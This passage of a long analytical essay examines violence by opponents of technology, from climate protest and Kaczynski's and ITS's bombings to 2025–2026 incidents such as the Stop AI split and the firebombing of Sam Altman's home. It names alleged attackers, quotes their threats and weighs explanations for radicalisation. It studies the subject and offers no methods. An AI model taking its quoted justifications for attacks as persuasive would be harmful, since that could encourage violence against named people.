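Few people seem to have reasoned this way. Thabourey sorts the responses to repression into four kinds. Some activists gave up a tactic or left. Extinction Rebellion, for example, apologised and stopped disrupting trains after a badly received action in London in 2019. Others tried to win back the public, as Extinction Rebellion did in 2023 when it agreed a three-day demonstration with the authorities. Just Stop Oil continued as before. Only a very small fringe turned to sabotage, chiefly a new group called Shut the System, which cut internet cables to insurance firms in early 2025. None of the thirty activists had committed sabotage or considered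 it, and their reasons included the risk of prison and a public backlash. One of them, however, expected others to turn to sabotage, and perhaps "even acts of terrorism".

Activists who recommend each other to a researcher are unlikely to lead him to a secret cell, and a person planning sabotage has good reason to deny it. The interviews also took place before courts imposed the longest prison sentences. An anonymous survey of Extinction Rebellion's British mailing list in December 2024, published in *Nature Climate Change* in March 2026, fills some of that gap. More than 10% of the respondents had been arrested, 34% said they had been under surveillance and 1% had been to jail. According to Extinction Rebellion UK, people who had not been arrested but feared punishment were less willing to take part in disruptive protest, while those who had been punished were more willing.

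This suggests that repression shrinks a movement and leaves the most committed people in it. It does not show that arrest makes anyone more radical. The people police arrested were probably keener on disruption to begin with, and those who gave up after an arrest may have left the mailing list before the survey went out. The survey also asked about intentions, and the researchers were interested in nonviolent disruption, so a respondent who felt bolder might have meant only another roadblock.

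Failure has not turned climate protesters into attackers either, at least so far. Global emissions have kept rising. One German poll found that street blockades had reduced support for the climate movement, and Extinction Rebellion's 2023 demonstration drew far fewer than the 100,000 people it had aimed for. Just Stop Oil ended its road and gallery protests in April 2025, claiming victory because the government had stopped issuing new oil and gas licences. Last Generation dropped its name and turned to other kinds of campaigning.

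Prospect's *The great schism in eco-activism* (2026), a review of the political scientist Thomas Zeitzoff's *No Option but Sabotage*, describes American activists who were excited when a gunman killed the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in December 2024. One veteran called the killing "great". Eighteen months later, the violence that seemed likely from such remarks had not occurred. The reviewer suspects that much of the talk was nostalgia from people who had been active before 2003. The British campaigners in another book he reviews find violence so unthinkable that they don't bother to reject it. The two groups hardly seem to know about each other, which may be fortunate, because few young climate protesters are around to hear the old saboteurs.

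In the table comparing the cases, the entries for certainty and moral equivalence are rough judgements about what prominent people in each movement said in public. Lemóniz, the only case in which opponents of the technology killed people, stands out in the column on networks but not in those two.

| Case | Certainty | Moral equivalence | Network structure | Divisible harm | Policing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
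| Nuclear power, United States | Moderate | Not central | Local groups, often with training | Yes, plant by plant | Mass arrests | Almost no violence; mixed results |
| Creys-Malville | Moderate | Not central | Loose coalition; attacker with ties to armed militants | Yes | Grenade killed one protester | Rocket attack, nobody hurt; reactor later closed |
| Lemóniz | Moderate | Not central | Peaceful movement beside an existing armed group | Yes | Civil Guard shot one protester dead | ETA killed five people; plant never opened |
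| Freeze | Conditional | Occasional | National campaign with local chapters | No | Light | Peaceful; won most state votes |
| Plowshares | Moderate to high | Strong | Small religious communities | Hardly | Long prison terms for some | Open property attacks |
| Norman Mayer | Unclear | Unclear | Alone, on the edge of a vigil | No | Police shot him dead | Threat without explosives |
| British and German climate groups | High, with dates | Common among some members | Public groups committed to nonviolence | Yes, in tiny parts | Many arrests; prison | Disruption; very little sabotage |

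## Attacks on scientists and technology sites before AI

Opponents of a nuclear reactor can win and go home if its owners close it or never start it. A few people have instead fought modern technology as a whole, which nobody can switch off. Most of them acted alone or in tiny cells and belonged to no campaign that could have expelled them. Some had read lawful critics of technology and may have picked up a fear or the name of a target from them.

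### Kaczynski's bombs

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 in a bombing campaign that lasted from 1978 until his arrest in 1996, according to Lubrano (2026) in *War Against Technology*. His targets included computer scientists, geneticists and airline executives. In 1995 *The Washington Post* printed his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, after he threatened to keep bombing.

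Kaczynski argued that humans are biologically incapable of adapting to a technological society. He saw technology as a single, self-sustaining system that enslaves even the people who seem to run it. On this view, killing a geneticist could do little direct good, since the system would continue without him. The harm was about as indivisible for Kaczynski as extinction is for Yudkowsky, yet he killed anyway. He wanted readers, and the bombings got them for him. One case can't refute a claim about how often such violence happens, but this one shows that telling an attacker his victims are replaceable may not address his motive.

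Kaczynski did not gain a movement, at least not for a long time. HSToday dates his influence on anarchists to the early 2010s, some fifteen years after his arrest. He said he had not found people able and willing to spend much time on research for him until 2011.

Kaczynski was well read in the literature of radical environmentalism, and his last two victims look like people a radical environmentalist would oppose. In December 1994 he killed Thomas Mosser, a public relations executive, and in April 1995 he killed Gilbert Murray, who ran a timber industry association. In a letter to *The New York Times* that spring, he accused Mosser's firm of helping Exxon repair its image after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, an accusation radical environmentalists had already made in print. But he added that he had attacked the firm less for any particular misdeed than because its business was manipulating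 people's attitudes. The environmental press may therefore have helped him find a target, but the reason he gave for the killing was mostly his own.

HSToday argues that Ted Kaczynski should not count as a radical environmentalist, because he wanted to destroy industrial society for the benefit of human beings and treated any gain to nature as secondary. Several radicals wrote to him eagerly after his arrest, but the friendships soon ended over this difference. Lubrano (2026) points out in *A Silent Escalation* that researchers have often classified him as an environmentalist anyway. The label matters a great deal because adding his three victims to the single death in Carson's American records would raise the movement's total to four.

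### Nanotechnology researchers in Mexico

In 2011 Individualists Tending Towards the Wild (ITS, from its Spanish initials), a group that credited Kaczynski as an inspiration, began sending bombs to Mexican academics. A bomb in April seriously injured an employee at a university outside Mexico City. Another, on 8 August, wounded two professors at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology. The intended victim, Armando Herrera Corral, directed a centre that helped turn research into products. Alejandro Aceves López, a robotics expert, was hurt because he was nearby. In its statement, the group expressed satisfaction that Aceves López had been hurt too, according to eSchool News' *Anti-technology group attacks university researchers* (2011).

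In a manifesto of more than 5,000 words, the group predicted that research on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, would turn the Earth into a "grey goo" ruled by intelligent machines. It wrote that defenders of the technology would one day realise it had been "a grave error to let it grow out of control". The group answered people who pointed to better medicine by calling the benefits a trap. It also named five other researchers, which made the manifesto a threat.

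The ETC Group, an environmental organisation that had campaigned for a moratorium on nanotechnology, was the obvious critic to blame. Its report *La inmensidad de lo mínimo* (ETC Group, 2003) describes four risky leaps in the technology, starting with the bulk manufacture of nanoparticles, a much more ordinary worry than runaway machines. After the August bombing, Silvia Ribeiro, the organisation's director for Latin America, said that it absolutely condemned the attacks and promoted open and informed debate between scientists and society.

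The two groups differed in their aims as well as in the methods Ribeiro distinguishes. A government imposes a moratorium on a whole field and can later lift it, and injuring a professor does not bring one about. Ribeiro's answer can't show whether years of public alarm about nanotechnology influenced the bombers, but there is little reason to think they needed the ETC Group to become alarmed. The manifesto's most frightening image, "grey goo", comes from a 1986 book by K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who was nanotechnology's best-known promoter. He used the phrase for machines that copy themselves until they have consumed the living world.

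The attacks also did not happen where the technology was most advanced. Arturo Barba, a Mexican science journalist, found it strange that such a group would strike in Mexico, and even stranger that it chose the Monterrey Institute when other centres did more advanced work. Manuel Torres, who directed the physics institute at the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), saw no reason to give up the research, but he thought scientists would have to consider how they talked about it.

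### Which killings did the group commit?

ITS may not have killed any nanotechnology scientists, though Lubrano writes that it killed one in Mexico in 2011. He seems to mean Ernesto Méndez Salinas, whom gunmen shot in Cuernavaca that November. UNAM's staff record, *Ernesto Mendez Salinas*, places him at its Biotechnology Institute and lists biochemistry and biotechnology among his fields, but doesn't mention nanotechnology. ITS claimed the killing in a 2016 statement, according to Plumas Atómicas' *Grupo eco-terrorista se adjudica el asesinato de trabajador de la UNAM*. Investigators blamed a criminal gang with no connection to ITS.

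The other killings it claimed are no better established.

| Death that ITS claimed | What investigators concluded |
|---|---|
| Biotechnologist shot in Cuernavaca, 2011 | A criminal gang killed him |
| Computing student shot in Mexico City, 2016 | Armed robbery, by the account given before the group's claim |
| Chemistry administrator stabbed at UNAM, 2016 | A co-worker killed him in an argument |
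| Student strangled at UNAM, 2017 | Her boyfriend killed her |
| Priest stabbed in his church, 2017 | A personal dispute |

Mexican investigators can be wrong, and officials may find it less embarrassing to blame a crime on robbers than on terrorists. But a security camera had filmed the strangled student's boyfriend beating her. The evidence that ITS caused the injuries from the 2011 bombs is much stronger, since the authorities attributed the August attack to the group. They also blamed ITS for an explosion that hurt three workers at a courier company that autumn, though the group never claimed it.

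Lubrano notes that ITS had claimed 48 attacks before its activity declined. That total partly reflects boasting, since a small group that wants the public to fear it gains from every murder it can claim. Counting the claims as killings would make fear of nanotechnology seem far deadlier than the evidence supports.

By 2016 the group hardly seemed to be warning anyone. "We do NOT believe in a 'better tomorrow'," it declared in its statement about the chemistry administrator, quoted by VICE News. It had come to regard any citizen as a fair target. HSToday reports that it later expressed support for the Christchurch mosque shootings and for Covid-19 because both had damaged society. An academic study of everything it published between 2011 and 2020 found that its propaganda did not try to persuade or recruit. Kaczynski had repudiated the group in 2012.

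People who warn of a catastrophe think mass death would be bad, but ITS welcomed a pandemic. Fear of grey goo therefore can't explain what the group did later, though it may have played a part in 2011. The members may have lost hope of preventing the disaster and begun to celebrate it, or they may have wanted to hurt people from the start and found nanotechnology a convenient reason.

### Genoa, the phone masts and Berlin

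On 7 May 2012 an attacker shot a nuclear engineering executive in the leg in Genoa. A group belonging to the Informal Anarchist Federation, a network also responsible for various bombings, claimed the shooting. Leigh Phillips reported the attack for *Nature*, and Physics Today's *Scientists under attack by eco-anarchist groups* (2012) summarises his article. Phillips wrote that the attackers blamed technology and even civilisation for the world's ills, and considered scientists "the handmaidens of capitalism". He also cited a Swiss report that found increased international contact among such groups. Italy's ordinary opponents of nuclear power had a narrower complaint, and had already won a referendum against new reactors the year before.

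In spring 2020, people in Britain and the Netherlands set fire to dozens of mobile phone masts, many of them apparently in the false belief that 5G, the newest kind of mobile network, caused or spread Covid-19. Some believers also threatened telephone engineers in the street, and psychologists soon surveyed the public to see whether belief in the theory went together with approval of such violence. The theory spread mostly online, so no organisation had the authority to tell believers to stop. The masts were also easy to reach, and someone who thought that each one made the neighbours ill could believe that burning one would help. Lubrano mentions attacks on 5G networks, including some in North America, while discussing the appeal of anti-technology violence to the far right, but a person could also burn down a mast out of fear, without any ideology.

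In Germany, a far-left network called the Vulkangruppe ("volcano group") has sabotaged railways, power lines and other infrastructure since 2011. Lubrano counts at least 13 attacks. The best known, in 2024, stopped production for several days at Tesla's factory outside Berlin. The company put the damage at several hundred million euros. In January 2026 the group claimed an attack on power cables in Berlin that cut off 45,000 homes and at least 2,000 businesses. The group said it was resisting the fossil fuel industry and the data centres that AI requires, and protecting the Earth and those who live on it.

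Fifteen years of sabotage without a policy of killing people looks like restraint and resembles the Earth Liberation Front's record, but the Berlin attack weakens the comparison. According to HSToday, four hospitals were among the places that lost power, in the middle of winter. Blacking out a district puts strangers at risk even if the attackers wish them no harm, because the attackers cannot know who depends on a machine to breathe. An arsonist, by contrast, can check that a building is empty before burning it.

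### Lubrano's account of anti-technology extremism

Mauro Lubrano, who lectures in international relations at the University of Bath, has tried to fit these attackers into one framework, which starts with three kinds of grievance. A material grievance concerns work and income, like that of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. An ontological grievance is that technology cuts people off from nature and from each other. An existential grievance is that technology endangers humanity's survival. Lubrano places the violent strand in the third category.

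The categories overlap more than this suggests. The Luddites had a material grievance and destroyed nearly a thousand knitting frames in three months. Kaczynski's complaint, that people cannot adapt to technological society, seems at least as ontological as existential. An attacker's grievance may therefore be a poor guide to how extreme his attacks will be.

Lubrano then describes three milieus, by which he means loose political scenes with their own writings and habits:

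- Insurrectionary anarchists believe that a technological elite is building a "prison-society". They attack infrastructure, companies and research centres, and with some exceptions they avoid killing.
- Eco-extremists, such as ITS, believe that nature and technology are at war. They approve of indiscriminate attacks on people they call the "hypercivilised".
- Eco-fascists believe that technology has weakened the bond between a race and its land. Their enemies are non-white people and "race traitors", and they favour mass murder.

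He says all three milieus expect an apocalypse and think it has begun or is close. They are not equally deadly, though, so that expectation doesn't determine how violent people become. The difference corresponds fairly closely to whom each milieu regards as the enemy. This fits the typology by Busher and his colleagues, which includes how members define their enemies among the internal brakes on violence. It doesn't explain everything, because ITS approved of killing almost anybody and may have killed no one, perhaps because very small groups are often incompetent.

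The framework can't show whether apocalyptic belief causes attacks, because Lubrano treats an apocalyptic outlook as one of the features that define these extremists.

Lubrano's last distinction is between two kinds of target. Attacks on people who represent technology, such as researchers and chief executives, are meant to set an example that others will follow, which anarchists have long called "propaganda of the deed". Attacks on power lines, railways and data centres are meant to hasten the collapse of the whole system. This second aim gives a saboteur some reason to repeat the attack on a larger scale, because ten blackouts might bring down a system that survived one. Lubrano concludes that the strategy tends towards escalation. Kaczynski and the gunman in Genoa fit the first pattern and the Vulkangruppe fits the second, though its members say their aim is to disrupt particular industries.

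It is hard to establish whether the violence is growing, because no complete database of anti-technology attacks exists. Lubrano says that existing databases have missed some attacks and scattered others among categories such as "anarchist", "radical environmentalist" and "right-wing". He infers an escalation from examples, and recent examples are easier to find. Any total would also depend heavily on a few decisions about what to include. Lubrano cites the 2019 shooting in El Paso, Texas, as typical eco-fascist violence, but the gunman chose his victims because he thought they were Hispanic. He killed 23 people, more than seven times as many as Kaczynski, so counting the massacre as anti-technology violence would make it dominate the death toll.

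### When nobody seems responsible

Kaczynski thought that technology had no real masters. In *War Against Technology*, Lubrano takes up a related theory that AI can seriously harm people who cannot trace the harm to anyone's decision. A company's new software might make a clerk's job unnecessary, though no executive ever decided to get rid of her. An algorithm might reject a man's claim for benefits, though the engineers who designed it months earlier had never heard of him. The theory predicts that this "accountability gap" will lead people to turn their anger on people and buildings they can see, such as a chief executive, a local politician who approved a data centre, or the data centre itself.

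Nobody has tested this theory on a representative set of attacks. Its proponents acknowledge that hundreds of millions of people have such grievances, while only a handful are alleged to have acted on them. They therefore present grievance as necessary for violence and say that other causes determine who acts.

The theory is also in tension with the earlier research on political violence it relies on. That research found that discontented people are more likely to act when they have somebody specific to blame. If AI leaves them with nobody to blame, the simplest prediction is that they will stay angry and do nothing. The theory needs to explain when anger shifts to a substitute target and when it fades, because otherwise either result would fit it.

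The idea of an accountability gap also fits some fears of AI better than others. The clerk doesn't know whom to blame, but a person who expects AI to cause human extinction usually does, since only a few companies build the most capable systems and their leaders are famous. Anti-abortion gunmen also thought they knew exactly which doctor was responsible.

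## Threats and attacks over AI, 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, a protest group in San Francisco warned the leading AI companies that one of its founders might be dangerous. Five months later, someone threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the evidence about violence by people who fear extinction from AI comes from these two episodes. The other incidents involve vaguer threats or people with different complaints.

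### Stop AI and Sam Kirchner

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), they bonded over civil resistance and direct action, which PauseAI did not allow. In 2024 they founded Stop AI, which wants a permanent worldwide ban on artificial superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people. Its members blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest. They took their methods from Gene Sharp, an American scholar of nonviolent struggle, whose list of tactics includes sit-ins, obstruction and deliberately going to prison.

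PauseAI is much stricter. It counts property damage as violence and forbids volunteers to trespass or block an entrance. Its American organisation, PauseAI US, makes volunteers sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law. Organisers check the signs at its protests and reject some, such as those showing blood. They also forbid figurative language that somebody might take as a threat, and one volunteer makes sure the crowd doesn't obstruct the pavement. Even with these rules, PauseAI US still tells AI companies that they are putting the entire world at risk.

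Kirchner had often declared his commitment to nonviolence, and his friends believed him. He also thought that AI smarter than humans was close and would almost certainly kill everyone, and he often talked about the possibility that it would kill his sister. On Sunday 16 November 2025 he argued with other organisers over the wording of a message for a demonstration. Matthew Hall, whom members had elected leader less than three weeks earlier, says that Kirchner demanded access to the group's money that evening and, when Hall refused, punched him several times in the head.

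The next morning Kirchner apologised, by Hall's account, but complained that the movement was progressing too slowly. "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me," Hall remembers him saying. Members called the police, who apparently did nothing, and Stop AI expelled him. Later that week he missed a court hearing over a February arrest at OpenAI. That Friday, members found his home in West Oakland unlocked and empty, so they went back to the police and alerted security staff at the major AI companies.

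WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reported that OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside that afternoon. Somebody had called the police about a man making threats near the company's offices, and an archived police radio recording alleged that he might have bought weapons. But a senior member of OpenAI's security team told staff there was no sign of an active threat, and Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat. Kirchner may never have intended to attack anyone, but his colleagues decided not to wait for better evidence after seeing one alleged assault and hearing him renounce nonviolence.

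In its public statement, Stop AI named Kirchner and disavowed what he had done. The group also told him that it cared about him and that, as far as anyone knew, he had not yet crossed a line he couldn't come back from. The statement ended, "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum found that slogan inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people feared an attack, and wrote that Kirchner's time working on AI issues had to be over. Stop AI was addressing both a missing friend and the people he might hurt, who hardly wanted to read the kind of message that might bring him home.

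Kirchner was still missing in mid-April 2026, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI meet the anti AI groups facing questions* (2026). By then Stop AI said it had removed both founders, Kirchner and Reichstadter, in 2025, while UnHerd reported that Reichstadter had left that August amid internal disputes. Reichstadter shared Kirchner's fear, had also rejected PauseAI's caution, and had also lost his place in the group they founded. He went to jail in early December 2025 for allegedly disobeying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises, but nobody accused him of threatening a person.

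Kirchner broke with nonviolence while he was losing influence over Stop AI. Hall wanted a more hopeful message that did not just frighten people, and he thought this had made Kirchner feel "betrayed and scared". Paul Hill's church had also expelled him before he killed anyone, but Hill found 33 people to sign his defence of killing. Kirchner is not known to have found similar support.

### The firebomb at Sam Altman's home

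Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to the top of a gate and hurt nobody. Later that morning, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where security staff said he had threatened to burn down the building and kill anyone inside.

State prosecutors charged him with eight crimes, including the attempted murders of Altman and a security guard, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He pleaded not guilty to all eight charges on 5 May. Federal prosecutors charged him separately with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that covers firebombs in federal law. In the Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related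 To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the US attorney said his office would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials.

Prosecutors base their account of the motive largely on a document that police say Moreno-Gama was carrying. An FBI agent describes its three parts in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026). The first, "Your Last Warning", states that he had killed or attempted to kill Altman, and lists names and addresses that apparently belong to executives, board members and investors in AI. The second discusses "our impending extinction". The third is a letter to Altman in case he survived, telling him to take his survival as a divine sign and redeem himself. The agent adds that Moreno-Gama appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day.

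He may have written that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example". If so, he hoped to inspire more attackers, as in the anarchists' propaganda of the deed. Yudkowsky's argument that AI executives are replaceable would not dissuade someone with that aim. However, the agent selected these passages to justify an arrest and acknowledged leaving out other facts, so they may not accurately show how he reasoned.

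### Illness or mission?

The defense and prosecution disagree about his state of mind. In April his public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had a history of autism and mental illness and that an acute mental health crisis seemed to have driven his actions. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said there was no evidence of a mental health problem. She saw "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be", according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*.

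Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* describes a bail hearing in May. Ward said that Moreno-Gama had studied at a community college, worked at a pizzeria and had no criminal record before his health declined. He had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February and had received more than one diagnosis. The prosecutor complained that the defence had blacked out most of the doctor's report it handed over. Ward answered that she did not have to hand over more until 30 days before trial.

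Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that Moreno-Gama might be "seriously mentally ill" but kept him in jail, citing the danger to the public and the time he had allegedly spent planning. A person who is psychotic, meaning out of touch with reality, can still pursue a plan for weeks.

At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, which is treatment in place of ordinary prosecution, but his lawyers were not seeking it at that stage. Ward said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence justifies a trial. He had not been tried, and the law presumes him innocent.

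The defence has also called the case "a property crime at best", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Whether the attacker meant to kill is for a court to decide, but throwing a firebomb at a home at night was violent either way.

### What Moreno-Gama's 34 messages can show

Within days, commentators were calling Moreno-Gama a PauseAI activist. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) responded that he had joined its public chat server on Discord about two years earlier and had posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. He held no role, attended no events and took part in no campaigns. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as was routine after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that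 investigators might need them.

PauseAI's critics rely on much the same record. RealClearMarkets ran a headline tracing a path from Discord to Molotov cocktails. Both sides accept that he spent time on the server, but they disagree about what that makes him. Thirty-four messages in two years is about one every three weeks, which is very little for an activist. But someone who rarely posts can still read every day, and PauseAI's figures don't show how much he read or what he made of it.

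The accounts also appear to conflict over calls for violence. The Week's *AI* reports that before his arrest Moreno-Gama posted about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors have charged with murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson. That is hard to read as anything but approval of killing. If he posted it somewhere other than PauseAI's server, both accounts can be true. Discord said it banned him for "off-platform behavior", which suggests that it was not acting on anything he had written on Discord, though it might not have searched his old messages before deciding.

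Each side can cite the warning he received, because it suggests both that the moderators were paying attention and that they had some reason to worry about him. But moderators of a public forum must see many ambiguous remarks from people who never hurt anyone. Treating each one as a sign of danger would produce the many false alarms that make rare violence so hard to predict.

### Weaker evidence

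Days before the attack on Altman's home, a gunman in Indianapolis fired 13 shots at a city councilman's front door. The councilman had approved a data centre and reported finding obscene notes that opposed such projects, according to Raw Story's *Industry giants panicking as opposition to AI intensifies with unprecedented speed*. This incident has the clearest motive of the lesser-known ones, if whoever left the notes also fired the gun. But opponents of data centres mostly complain about water and electricity bills, so opposing one doesn't imply a fear of human extinction.

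There was also gunfire at Altman's home after the firebombing. The choice of house hints at a grievance about AI but does not establish one, because a famous billionaire attracts hostility for many reasons. In an alleged plot in June 2026, data centres were only one of several motives, so counting it as an attack over AI would overstate AI's role.

Threats are more common than attacks and harder to interpret. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes police records of several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. On 15 April, five days after the firebombing, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby carrying an envelope with a senior executive's name on it. He told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The police made no arrest. He may have meant this as a threat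 or as a sincere warning.

That same month, another man, who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name, allegedly threatened online to skin the children of its employees. The reported motive was a private grudge. He accused the company of theft and described the threat as punishment for it.

In early December 2026, South Korean police raided the home of a man who had threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. He had made the threat to Claude, the company's chatbot, apparently as a joke after its answers frustrated him, according to Digital Journal's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026). Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, and some get angry. If companies and police start recording what angry users type, the number of recorded threats against AI companies could rise sharply without any change in the danger, much as recorded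 threats against abortion clinics jumped when the National Abortion Federation widened its category.

### The Zizian killings

Some accounts of violence over AI begin with the Zizians, a small group around Jack LaSota, who wrote online as Ziz. Investigators have linked the group to the deaths of a member's parents in Pennsylvania at the end of 2022, and of a landlord in California and a Border Patrol agent in Vermont in January 2025. Prosecutors have charged several people. Some in the group had loose ties to the San Francisco Bay Area's rationalist community, where fear of extinction from AI is common, and LaSota had written about that risk.

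None of the victims worked on AI. The landlord, Curtis Lind, had been in a dispute with members over rent and was due to testify against people accused of an earlier attack on him. The Border Patrol agent died during a traffic stop. It is hard to see how anyone could have expected these deaths to delay an AI system. AI was also only one of the group's concerns, along with its own theories of the mind, a militant form of veganism and a long feud with rationalist organisations.

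The killings may still be relevant to the network explanation, because a few people cut themselves off from a larger community that disapproved of them and came to depend on one another. But that could happen to a group with almost any beliefs, and counting these deaths as AI violence would make fear of AI seem deadlier than it has been in the known attacks on AI companies and their leaders.

### The quarrel over blame

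Hours after the attack on his home, Altman published a photograph of his husband and their small child, hoping it might dissuade the next attacker. He wrote that fear about AI was justified, but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". *The New Yorker* had published a long investigation of him and OpenAI days earlier. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) also quotes Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that warns of extreme risks from technology. He said that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI".

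Many people answered that the industry had started the frightening talk. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) points out that technology executives have spent years describing AI as a source of cyberattacks, biological weapons, mass unemployment and perhaps human extinction. The week of the firebombing, Anthropic said that its new model, Mythos, was too dangerous to release to the public. Futurism similarly says that Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, can both sound like "doomers", the usual insult for people who predict that AI will end in disaster.

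The reply points to some hypocrisy, but it doesn't refute Altman. If frightening language endangers people, it does so no matter who uses it, so executives and campaigners may both have contributed. Executives' own warnings may even put them in more danger than their critics' warnings do, because an executive who says his product could kill everyone also identifies himself as responsible.

The industry's warnings continued after April. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, the head of its alignment research, who was staying, agreed publicly that AI could kill humanity. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that critics hear hypocrisy or marketing when companies give such warnings while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to develop AI faster. It also offers the more charitable explanation that people inside the laboratories see new models weeks before anyone else. If that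 is right, a sincere employee faces the same dilemma as a sincere campaigner, since keeping quiet about a real danger could also lead to deaths.

Other critics had blamed the campaigners' ideas since Kirchner's disappearance. In *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, Techdirt asked readers to examine how abstract fears of technology turn into threats against the people who build it. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the AI safety movement, told a reporter that someone can believe AI threatens human extinction and be committed to nonviolence, but that the belief inclines people to think "maybe any measure might be justifiable". This charge is more careful than the claim that the belief logically commits a person to violence. It concerns what people are likely to conclude, so settling it requires evidence about how people who hold the belief actually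 respond to it.

PauseAI called the attempt to discredit it "as opportunistic as it is wrong". Its main argument was that without organised, peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. This is a campaigner's version of the network explanation, and Moreno-Gama is an awkward example for it because he had belonged to PauseAI's online community for two years, and moderators had told him once that a message went too far. PauseAI can reply that he never really joined, since he came to no events and knew the group mostly through what he read online, but its critics can answer that reading it was enough to frighten him.

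Some organisations had disciplined their own people before anyone was attacked. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction that Altman and Amodei signed, hired the podcaster John Sherman to lead its public engagement. It soon parted with him after learning that he had once called burning down AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the risks. Dismissing him distanced the Center from his remark but did not end his campaigning. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that he went on to launch his own organisation to warn the public about extinction.

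### Testing the explanations

Certainty framing may help explain both main cases. Kirchner reportedly thought extinction was almost certain and close, and the document attributed to Moreno-Gama calls it "impending". But Reichstadter had devoted himself to the same cause without threatening anybody, and more than a quarter of American voters say extinction from AI is likely. The best evidence for this explanation is the quarrel inside Stop AI, where the man who wanted the gloomier message also allegedly gave up on nonviolence, though his despair might have caused both.

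There is less support for moral equivalence, since none of the passages that prosecutors have quoted compares building AI to murder or genocide. The list of names and the demand that Altman redeem himself suggest that the writer held individuals guilty, as Hill did. A claim of equivalence may appear elsewhere in the document, or the writer may have felt no need for one, since someone who expects a company to kill everyone hardly needs a comparison to condemn it.

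The two men differed in their personal ties. Kirchner was at the centre of a small group and broke with it within days. The other members could not hold him back, but they knew him well enough to notice the change and warn the companies. Nobody in the movement seems to have known Moreno-Gama that well. His lawyer described a supportive family and church, but the prosecutor answered that this support had not stopped him. Anyone relying on the network explanation therefore has to specify which ties matter. A parent or pastor may not know what someone has been reading about AI, and may never get the chance to argue with him about it.

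A personal crisis explains the timing of the Altman attack better than anything a campaigner said that spring. Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's server about two years earlier, so his interest in the danger of AI was not new. His lawyer said he started seeing a psychiatrist in February and was psychotic by April. If that is right, illness may explain why he acted when he did, and fear of AI may explain why he went to Altman's house. But the evidence of his illness comes from the defence, and prosecutors had seen only part of the medical report by May.

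Kirchner reportedly thought peaceful protest was too slow. That is a belief about efficacy, but no one has reported that he expected violence to work better. The man who wrote "Your Last Warning" evidently did expect that, or at least hoped others would follow. Neither man had suffered the kind of police violence that killed Vital Michalon at Creys-Malville. Kirchner had been arrested, but nine months before he broke with Stop AI, so the arrest is an unlikely trigger.

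Closed political channels don't explain much here either. Opponents of data centres have stopped or delayed $64 billion worth of projects in two years, according to The Week, and voters in Festus, Missouri, removed local politicians who had approved one. Somebody still shot at the door of the Indianapolis councilman, who had voted for a data centre. The gunman may have felt that the vote left him no political way to object, but opponents elsewhere were getting results through elections.

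The evidence is mixed on whether violence is more likely when a harm is divisible, meaning it can be prevented piece by piece. Frightening one politician might block a data centre, but extinction can't be prevented piecemeal. If so, violence should concentrate around data centres rather than AI executives. Both have been targets, and there have been so few attacks that one or two more could change this result.

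## What data on offenders say about belief and personal ties

Sam Kirchner and Daniel Moreno-Gama had very different ties to other activists, but two cases can't show whether personal ties matter in general. Studies that compare hundreds or thousands of offenders can give better evidence, though researchers have found it much easier to learn whom an offender knew than what he believed.

### The PIRUS database

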